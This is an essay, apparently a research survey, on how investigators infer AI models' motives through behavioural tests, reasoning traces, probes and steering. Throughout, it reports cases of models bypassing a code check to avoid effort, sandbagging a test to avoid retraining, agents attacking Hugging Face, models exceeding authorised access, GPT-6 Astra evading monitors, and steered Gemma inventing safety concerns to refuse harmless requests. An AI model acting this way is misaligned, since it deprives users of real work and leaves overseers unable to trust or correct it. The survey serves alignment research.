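*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew the action went against the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The distinction matters because a filter that blocks destructive commands might be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to do harm would look for a way around it.

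*Model Incrimination* sets out a protocol for model forensics and applies it in six simulated workplaces where a model can take actions. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted. They then change the prompt or the environment and check whether the model does what each hypothesis predicts. Written reasoning can be misleading, but the protocol uses it mainly to suggest hypotheses and relies mostly on behavioural tests to decide between them.

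In one environment, a user asks Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it acts, to add an automatic check for a certain type of error to a software library. The library already contains many such errors, so the check stops the model from saving its work. The model can either fix all the errors or violate its instructions and bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

Kimi's reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should use the workaround less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and its use of the workaround did fall smoothly as the investigators removed errors.

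That result doesn't rule out an honest mistake about the job, since a model might reasonably think that the request covers fixing three errors but not 300. To test this, the investigators described the situation in the third person and asked Kimi what should be done. If Kimi had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did.

They then asked whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide the shortcut, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Kimi was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly. They concluded that Kimi really was avoiding effort, but found no substantial evidence that it knew it was acting against the user's wishes.

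The evidence supports the first half of the verdict much better than the second. Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or known that the user would object and been unwilling to hide what it had done. The investigators acknowledge these possibilities and say they could easily be wrong.

Another environment tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe testing a version on DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model. The prompt says that the developers want to find out whether the model can be deployed. A file then says that if it scores above 50% on an arithmetic test, they will not deploy it and will train it to lose the skill. R1 can score close to 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less.

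In its reasoning, R1 often quoted the sentence about deployment, combined it with the rule in the file, and concluded that the user was asking for a low score. This suggests that R1 was trying to do what it thought the user wanted, although another obvious explanation is that it was trying to protect itself or get deployed.

Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence about deployment, made the file longer, and marked the section on consequences as meant only for developers. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5%. In another version, they moved the consequences to a list of changes at the end of the file, with a note that the policy still applied, and the rate fell to 4.2%. R1 got low scores by accident almost that often when it had every reason to do well. The combined changes also reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's intent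 fully explains the behaviour.

"Fully" is slightly too strong. The edits made the request clearer, but they also made the consequences less prominent and, in the first version, told the model to ignore them, so a model that wanted to be deployed might also have scored higher. A cleaner test would leave the consequences where they were and add one sentence saying that the user wants the highest possible score. A model following the user's wishes should then do well, while a model seeking deployment should still underperform.

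### Designing environments that separate motives

Gerson and Aditya built more than 20 environments and drew design principles from them. Several of these principles help rule out a second motive that would lead to the same action as the first. One is that the user's intent should be clear, because otherwise obedience and self-interest may both lead to a low score, as they did with R1. They use the shutdown test as their example of unclear intent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised their work, so it isn't independent support for that reading.

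The environment also shouldn't suggest the action it is meant to test. In one early design, a model had to report on every file in a folder, one of which was a note from a supposed earlier copy of itself. The note warned that mentioning it would lead to "corrective training" and told the model to leave it out. A model that omitted the file might have done so to avoid retraining or just because the note told it to.

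Realism matters for a similar reason. If a guessing game stores its secret number in an easy-to-find file, the model may treat finding the file as the real puzzle. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that the model should have a legitimate way to do the job, because a bad action reveals little when the model had no good option.

A good design then varies something that is relevant to one motive but not to another. In a companion study, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files show that its biggest client uses the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added concerns about this to the email, which Aditya and Gerson count as whistleblowing. Kimi mentioned ethics, the law and investors' interests, among other things, in its reasoning.

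Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to around 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several of the possible reasons together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but had a noticeable effect once they had removed several other reasons. This can happen whenever more than one reason is sufficient on its own. If either ethics or the risk to investors would make a model speak up, removing just one changes nothing, so an investigator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

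The most informative test changed only who would receive the email. If Kimi disclosed the surveillance purely for ethical reasons, it should do so at similar rates to most recipients, or perhaps more often to people who could act on it. If the reason was financial harm, it should mainly tell people with money at stake. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake matters.

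They are probably right that ethics isn't the whole explanation. But the pattern also fits a model that follows business custom, since companies normally tell their boards things they wouldn't tell a landlord or a reporter. To test whether custom or financial stake explains the pattern, an investigator could write to someone who has a lot of money at risk but wouldn't normally receive confidential information, such as a small private lender.

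Some researchers have begun to automate parts of this work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a pipeline called CHIVE that generates explanations of a model's behaviour and edited inputs to test them. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, varies twelve features of an environment independently and estimates how much each affects unsanctioned behaviour. Six of the features should matter if a model is pursuing instrumental goals such as self-preservation or acquiring resources, so the method directly tests the worry about shutdown.

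### Motives in real incidents

Nobody designs a real incident to separate an agent's possible motives, so investigators have to start with the records it leaves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined messages and written reasoning from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. They judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

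When the records are good enough, investigators can restart a model from a point before the harmful action and change the evidence it sees. Anthropic did this after several of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had first reported that the models appeared to believe the systems were part of a simulation, because statements to that effect appeared repeatedly in their reasoning. But when Anthropic gave one of them, Claude Mythos 5, clearer evidence that the system was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on their statements.

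Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found something similar in a separate incident involving the same model. As they gave it more evidence that its actions would affect real people who had nothing to do with the test, it increasingly said, when asked directly, that continuing would cause real harm. It still continued when they let it resume the task. Adding an explicit instruction not to proceed stopped it in most runs.

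The model could describe its action as harmful, but under these conditions that description had little effect on what it did, while an instruction had a much larger effect. However, the reruns took place in a simulation, and a model that noticed this would have had a reason to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded another model, GPT-6 Astra, from this analysis because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation.

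The gap between answers and actions also weakens one of the tests in the Kimi case. When the investigators asked about the situation in the third person, Kimi always advised fixing the errors, and they took this as evidence that it hadn't misunderstood the job. But a model that answers a direct question correctly may not be using that answer when it is several hours or several hundred errors into a task.

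## The model's written reasoning as evidence of what it chose

Investigators of single actions use a model's written reasoning mainly to form hypotheses, which they then test by changing the prompt. The reasoning can seem to show directly what the model was choosing, for example when it writes "ten lives matter more than any sum of money" and then answers "A".

How much a model's written reasoning can show about what it chose depends first on whether the model wrote it before or after its answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so reasoning that comes before an answer is part of the process that generates the answer and can help to cause it. An explanation that comes afterwards can't have caused the answer, so it is evidence about that process only if someone has shown that it reports the process accurately.

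For reasoning to be good evidence of what the model chose, changing the reasoning must change the answer. Otherwise the model could have written about lives but chosen for some other reason. The considerations in the reasoning must also be the ones that affected the answer, with nothing important missing. An explanation given after the answer can meet only this second condition. Researchers call reasoning or an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer.

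### Asking which attribute mattered most

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reasons models gave with the reasons implied by their choices. Four language models, each tested with and without reasoning, chose between two options, such as two drugs. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients keep taking it). Each was better than the other on at least one attribute, so there was no obvious answer. The model gave its choice, then named the most important attribute, as in "A. Safety."

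For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to the choices on 400 problems:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is how many levels better option A is on attribute $f$, from −2 to 2, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. The product $\beta_f d_f$ is the attribute's contribution to the choice. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence, and $\beta_0$ is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on adherence, the contributions are 1.5, −1 and 1. They add up to 1.5, so the model should pick A about 82% of the time. Efficacy contributes the most, which makes it what Freedman and Toni call the driver.

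On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute the model named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random, because when Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of answers.

The 61.0% figure probably understates the models' accuracy. Freedman and Toni define the driver by the choice that the formula predicts, and the formula was wrong in about a fifth of cases. In those cases the driver favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names an attribute in favour of its own choice can't match it. If models always name such an attribute, they matched the driver in 61.0/80.4, or about 76%, of the cases the formula predicted correctly. When a separate analysis defined the driver by the model's actual choice,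 the model named a different attribute in 42.0% of cases where the top two contributions were closest and 11.0% where they were furthest apart. Many of the mismatches, but not all, are therefore near-ties.

The formula could also be wrong about the driver, since it assumes that a model gives each attribute the same weight in every problem. To check, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the fitted driver differed from the attribute the model had named, and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models' answers varied between repeated runs. Still, an evaluator would have learned more about what influenced these choices from the choices themselves than from the model's explanation.

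Reasoning before choosing seemed to help the models identify what drove their choices. For three of the four models, the attribute the model named matched the one that drove its choice more often in every topic when it reasoned first. GPT-5-nano's match rate on software decisions rose from 36.8% to 55.2%. Ministral-3-14B's match rate fell in every topic, but its results with and without reasoning came from differently trained versions of the model.

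Even a perfect match would not fully show what the model was choosing. The prompt told the model to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years, so efficacy and safety were means to a goal the researchers had set. A model that answers "safety" may care about patients or be following the prompt.

### Borrowing the reasoning from another decision

The first condition, that changing the reasoning changes the answer, is easier to test. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid described in text. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and at each step it reasoned before moving left, right, up or down.

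One experiment combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had moved in a different direction. It cut the borrowed reasoning off after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and made the model choose immediately. It used 396 of these mismatched pairs and 396 controls, in which the prompt and the reasoning matched the same action. At the latest cut, the model preferred the action that matched the reasoning in 98.5% of the controls and 68.9% of the mismatched pairs.

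The prompt and the reasoning led to the same action in the controls but to different actions in the mismatched pairs, so only the mismatched pairs can show which one the model followed. It mostly followed the reasoning. Across the three cuts, it gave the action from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 59.8% to 67.3%, compared with 12.9% to 16.5% for the action from the prompt's own decision.

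The text therefore influences the action, but it need not mention everything that does. In 31.1% of the mismatched pairs, the model preferred some other action even when given most of the borrowed reasoning, so something besides that text also mattered. The experiment also can't show why the model wrote the reasoning. Suppose a model writes about the ten lives because its trainers would approve of that reason, and then answers "A" because of what it has written. If a researcher moves that paragraph to another prompt, the model may well follow it there too. The result would be the same if the model had written the paragraph out of concern for the ten people.

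Reasoning can also change an action just by supplying information. About 68% of the sentences the model wrote before settling on an action described the grid. If a description gives the wrong position, the model may move in the wrong direction while still trying to reach the same goal.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted ordinary reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made the model choose each time. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the model eventually stated its choice in the text, its preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. Much of what a model writes before its answer may therefore be closer to an explanation of a choice already made.

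The later reasoning can still affect the choice. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to double-check the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. When the model had been giving its eventual action a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second choice. At 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action only 9.6% of the time. A settled preference, which the model's own text didn't go on to change, could therefore still be changed by different text.

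### Editing the prompt to test an explanation

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline, which tests explanations by editing prompts on a large scale. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and another model looks for unexpected behaviour. That model then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one.

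A user asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. Random choice would have included it in about 4.3, so popularity seems to have added little, unless being last on the list was a disadvantage. An evaluator who trusted the reasoning would have recorded a preference for a famous show when the model was mostly choosing by position.

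In another case, a user wanted an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed Wilson as seeking peace in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of them its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 responses portrayed the leader as seeking peace. The reasoning here left out the most important influence, though it gave no false reason.

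Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model's behaviour helped a second model predict, given the original conversation, whether a particular edit would change that behaviour. The explanations that two Qwen models gave of their own behaviour made no difference to its accuracy. After training on CHIVE's findings, the models gave explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Three tools that describe a network's activations didn't help either. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but almost never connected the two.

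Training a model to answer "would this edit change your answer?" worked much better. The trained Qwen models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that read the same conversations. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well. At least for small models with this training, a model's account of its own choice seems no more trustworthy than an account from another well-informed model.

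Some of the tests concern approval directly. Users described a personal conflict and said who they thought was in the wrong. Karvonen and colleagues selected cases in which this opinion had reversed the model's verdict and asked the model to explain its answer. Before training, the two Qwen models mentioned the user's opinion in at most 1% of these cases. After training on explanations, Qwen3-8B mentioned it in 84% of them, but it also did so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made no difference because it agreed with the verdict the model would have given anyway. The larger model did better, mentioning the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had reversed the verdict and 31% of those where it had not.

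Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model by rewarding reasoning, written before its answer, that let another model predict how it would answer a changed question. One version of the training removed a planted cue from the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. This raised the predictor's score by 35 points on a measure that also penalises false alarms, so a model couldn't score well by always saying that the cue had influenced it. The other version made more general changes, such as asking for the least where the original asked for the most, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

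The situation of an evaluator with a short list of candidate objects is more like the first version. They could add an opinion from the user and train the model to report whether it affected its answer. But the improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an answer, so a model that learns to report one kind of influence may still omit a very similar one.

### Tracing a suggestion the model doesn't mention

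If the written reasoning leaves out an influence, researchers can look for it elsewhere in the model. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied Gemma-4-E4B and a small DeepSeek model. Both models had to judge whether the author of a post about a personal conflict was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

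With this suggestion, Gemma's agreement with the verdicts of an online community fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and DeepSeek's fell from 72.3% to 62.5%. Im and colleagues ran a keyword search on 500 responses from each model to prompts with the suggestion, and found acknowledgements of it in 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's. The search may have missed some. Even so, if we ignore random variation between runs, the suggestion must have changed at least 3.6% of Gemma's answers, while the search found acknowledgements in only 0.8% of its responses.

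Responses to the same prompt vary a great deal, which makes the effect of one sentence hard to isolate. Im and colleagues therefore take a response the model has already written, place it after both versions of the prompt, with and without the suggestion, and compare the probabilities the model gives to each next token. Because the response is identical, any difference comes from the suggestion. They then train a small network to edit the model's activations so that the probabilities under one prompt resemble those under the other, and look for the tokens where the edits have the greatest effect.

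Most of these tokens were in the final question or were line breaks, spaces and punctuation marks in the response. To test their effect, Im and colleagues copied the model's activations at those tokens from one version to the other. This closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as copying activations at random tokens did. Over 80% of the suggestion's influence remains untraced, and the method only works if a researcher already suspects a particular sentence and can remove it.

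Locating an influence also doesn't show what the model was choosing. A model might agree with the user to please them, or it might treat the user's opinion as evidence about who was in the wrong, and both could involve the same punctuation marks. A behavioural test might separate these explanations better if the prompt attributed the opinion to a well-informed stranger who will never see the answer. A model that wants to please the user would then have less reason to agree.

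Omissions like these may become more common. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, a model it began releasing in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade its monitors, though largely in tests that instructed them to. It has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary-looking text. It thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but choosing between two listed outcomes is probably one of those tasks.

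### From a plausible reason to an explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three claims that need increasingly strong evidence. Someone can claim to predict a decision, to give a plausible rationale for it, or to explain it. Wang is writing about language models that give accounts of human decisions, but the same distinctions apply to a model's account of its own choice. For the question about the ten people, they look like this:

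| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the model will choose to save ten people | it makes similar choices on new questions | why it chooses them |
| Rationale: the model can give a sensible reason | readers find its reason coherent and plausible | whether the reason had any effect |
| Explanation: the model chose A because ten people would live | its choices change with the lives saved and not with rival factors | whether this holds for other questions |

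Good predictions and a plausible rationale are not enough to establish an explanation. A model that picks whichever answer the user would approve of, and then writes about saving lives because that sounds best, could produce both. Wang accepts that a plausible rationale can suggest an explanation worth testing. To go further, a researcher has to say exactly what the explanation is about, rule out weaker accounts that would produce the same evidence, use a test suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the conditions tested.

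When the model writes "ten lives matter more than any sum of money", its explanation is that it chose based on the number of lives each option saves. The most obvious alternative is that it chose the option it expected the user to approve of. A researcher can independently vary whether option A saves ten people or none and whether the user hopes the model will choose A or the money. If the number of lives decides the answer, the model should choose A only when it saves ten people, whatever the user hopes for.

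Suppose the model follows the number of lives in all four versions. The researcher can then say that, for ten lives and this sum of money, the user's stated wishes didn't decide the answer. The model's sentence about lives is now better supported, but the support comes from the edits. A model that chooses whatever its trainers would approve of would probably give the same four answers.

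## Internal representations as evidence of what a model values

Two models may give the same answers and write the same reasons even if one chooses based on how many lives are saved and the other based on what its trainers would approve of. Researchers might still be able to distinguish the models by their activations, if some of these represent lives or approval. They look for such representations with probes, which are simple models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. They test what they find by steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction.

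### How probes and steering work

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of activations for every token and passes the results on to the next layer. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, each list has 5,376 numbers. A researcher who wants to know whether these numbers represent how much the model favours a task can train a probe in four steps:

1. Collect a few thousand tasks and fit a utility for each one to the model's choices.
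2. Run the model on each task and record its activations at one layer and one token.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the utilities from the activations.
4. Test the formula on tasks left out of the fit.

The simplest formula is linear:

$$\hat\mu = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the activations, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the probe's weights and $b$ is a constant. With two activations of 3 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 2, the predicted utility is 2.5. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to bring the predictions close to the utilities, with a penalty on large weights to keep the formula from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

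The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, which the researcher can use for steering. While the model is running, the researcher replaces the activations $x$ with

$$x' = x + c\,\bar n\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

and lets the later layers continue from there. Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at that layer and $c$ sets the strength. At $c = 0.06$, the added vector is 6% as long as typical activations. If the model's choices depend on what the probe reads, adding this vector at a task's tokens should make the model more likely to choose the task.

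A probe that predicts a model's choices may only be detecting the topic of the text. Suppose a model usually picks maths problems and avoids harmful requests. Its activations almost certainly represent a task's topic, because the model needs the topic to write a reply. A probe that adds points for maths and subtracts points for harm will then predict the choices well, even if nothing in the network represents how much the model favours anything. Similarly, a probe that predicts "A" in the question about the ten people may be detecting the number of people in option A, which the prompt states.

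Probes can also pick up the order of the options. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrects his earlier result. A small network had read a language model's activations and identified, with 95.2% accuracy, which of two replies a person preferred, but the test had always put the preferred reply first. When he reran it, the network was right in 94.9% of pairs with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Scoring every pair in both orders gave 64.7%. Kirin was studying people's preferences, but a probe for a model's preferences needs the same check if it reads two options together.

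### A direction that predicts and changes Gemma's choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call an evaluative representation, which represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, representing ice cream as cold is descriptive, while representing it as good is evaluative.

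They gave Gemma-3-27B and a larger open model, Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and had each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues do, then showed each model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the end of the user's message. Because their probe read each task alone, it could not favour a task for being listed first or second.

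The probe's scores correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues left one of 14 topics out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87, so the probe wasn't relying only on which topics each model likes. A probe trained on a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, predicted the utilities less well, especially on unfamiliar topics. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the encoder is much smaller than either model, and the models' representations may just describe each task in more detail.

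A better test keeps the task fixed and changes what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. For tasks on the named subject, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt gave the model conflicting tastes about a task, such as a love of cheese and a dislike of maths for a maths problem about cheese. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to make the character find a subject fascinating or dull. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma.

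The most demanding version reversed the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty, and read the probe after a written response to either a harmful request or a harmless rewrite of it. The table gives the average score for the harmful version minus the score for the harmless one:

| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Damien Kross |
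|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The responses were the same for both characters, so a description of the response alone can't explain the reversal in Gemma. But the gap reversed clearly only in Gemma, and only after a response. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at either point, it shrank towards zero without changing sign. A reversal also doesn't prove that a representation is evaluative, because adding an instruction to lie also reversed the text encoder's scores for true and false statements.

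In the third test, steering, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's, for 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. As the steering strength $c$ rose from −0.06 to +0.06, the chance that Gemma picked the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Steering along a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, but the effect is too large for that choice to explain it.

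Steering failed on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. At a strength of 0.05, the largest change in the chance of picking a task was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Steering Qwen up to 40 times as strongly never raised the change above 17 points. This was a pilot with ten pairs, and Qwen's architecture may need a different method. Even so, a researcher can't infer from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the information the probe detects.

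Even in Gemma, steering shows only that a push along this direction can change a choice. Gilg and colleagues tested whether ordinary choices depend on the direction by deleting it from the activations. Between 98% and 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction left between 75% and 96% the same, which suggests that removing one direction can be a large enough change to matter. They suggest that the choice depends on many directions, and that enough of the others remained to preserve it. Several other directions did predict utilities almost as well, though only on familiar topics.

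### The model, the character or a general scale

A direction that predicts Gemma's choices could represent a preference that the network has regardless of which character it plays, the preferences of the current character, or something more general, such as how good or acceptable something is. Gilg and colleagues tested these possibilities with seven characters, including the default assistant, a mathematician, a slacker and Kross.

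Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the assistant's probe tracked only the assistant's preferences, its scores should have about the same correlation with Kross's utilities. But when the researchers applied the probe to Gemma's activations while Gemma was playing Kross, the correlation was +0.24. For all 42 combinations of one character's probe with another character's activations, the probe's scores correlated better with the second character's utilities than the first character's utilities did. Steering with the assistant's probe also moved the six other characters' average chance of picking the steered task from about 5% to 95%.

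This counts against a fixed preference underlying every character. Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the probes' errors leaned towards the assistant's preferences, as one might expect if the assistant were the network's real self. The errors leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's preferences.

The sharing is only partial, though. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. Across the 30 combinations that leave out the assistant, a probe's scores correlated on average at 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on, and at 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing. These probes therefore detect a good deal that doesn't change with the character, such as the topic of the task.

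Whether a model's characters share internal representations may also depend on how the model is given those characters. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of describing the character in a prompt, the ordinary assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 when applied to the sadist, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 when applied to the assistant. But probes transferred better than the benchmark to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into a smaller Llama model. It isn't clear whether the size of the model, the training or the character explains the difference.

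Other results suggest that the direction represents something broader than a liking for tasks. The probe gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. Steering upwards raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering downwards made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. When Gemma played Kross, upward steering made its answers more malicious, but the same steering never made the default assistant malicious.

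The evidence from Gemma best fits a scale that prompted characters partly share and that represents how favourable something is for the character in play. The evidence is less informative about what "favourable" means. A task's score on this scale might represent how much the character wants the task or how well the task fits the instructions. Gilg and colleagues argue against the second possibility because steering made Kross pick harmless tasks, which his instructions told him to despise. This result rules out a general setting for obedience, but the network could still mark each task by how well it fits the instructions and pick the task with the higher mark. Raising the mark on a harmless task would then make the model pick it, just as raising a desire for it would. Gilg and colleagues accept that some explanations based on instructions remain open.

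### A map and a plan in a grid world

In the persona study, nobody knew in advance what Gemma valued. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model a goal and looked for a matching map and plan in its activations. They used gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also tested on a grid. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid and asked for one move along the shortest path to a goal square.

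In initial behavioural tests, the model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid, flipping it along its diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. These changes would have exposed a habit like moving right, which the CoinRun agent had learned.

A second set of changes did show the model pursuing a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, it still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. However, the prompt also explained that a key opens doors and must be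 collected first, so the model may have been following advice that no longer applied.

They then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Given the coordinates of a square, the probe classified it as a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. A small neural network classified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The neural network placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was worse at finding walls.

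Arghal and colleagues checked whether the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal if the grid had matched the decoded map, and found that 57.9% would have been, on average. They conclude that inaccurate representations explain a substantial share of the failures, and that the model was still pursuing the goal in those cases.

The study's other figures weaken this conclusion. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. On the largest grids, 12.8% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map, but 13.1% were optimal only on the real one. The decoded map therefore explained the model's moves no better than the grid in the prompt. With only four possible moves, some mistakes would also be optimal on an unrelated map by chance, and the study doesn't report how many. The fit improved when the analysis allowed several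 possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

The map and the plan changed as the model reasoned. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, a probe also predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1% of cases, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction.

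Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by copying activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying them at every layer always did. But replacing the activations at every layer for the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The experiment therefore adds little to what a behavioural test could show, and it is still unclear whether the model uses the part of its activations that the probe read.

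### Which part is the preference

Better tools might overcome these difficulties, but even a complete description of a network would not settle which part of it, if any, is a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong extends this theorem to systems whose inner workings are known. He distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent does in every situation. White-box access also reveals its algorithm. Structured white-box access adds labels for the purpose of each part of the algorithm.

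A diagram of an AI system might show observations feeding into two boxes, labelled "beliefs" and "preferences", which both feed into a third that selects an action. If someone erases the labels, the diagram doesn't show how to put them back, because "beliefs" and "preferences" could be swapped and every arrow would still be permissible. An observer could also shrink these two boxes until they only pass information along, and label everything else "action selector". This is the fixed rule from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem again. Choosing the simplest labelling makes the problem worse because it favours this version, which doesn't need to specify where the real boundaries lie.

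The same ambiguity affects the question about the ten people. Suppose part of a network computes a number for each option, and the rest picks the option with the higher number. A researcher could label the number "how much the model wants this" or "how much the model thinks its trainers would approve of this". Both labels fit the computation if the model always wants an option more when it expects its trainers to approve of it more.

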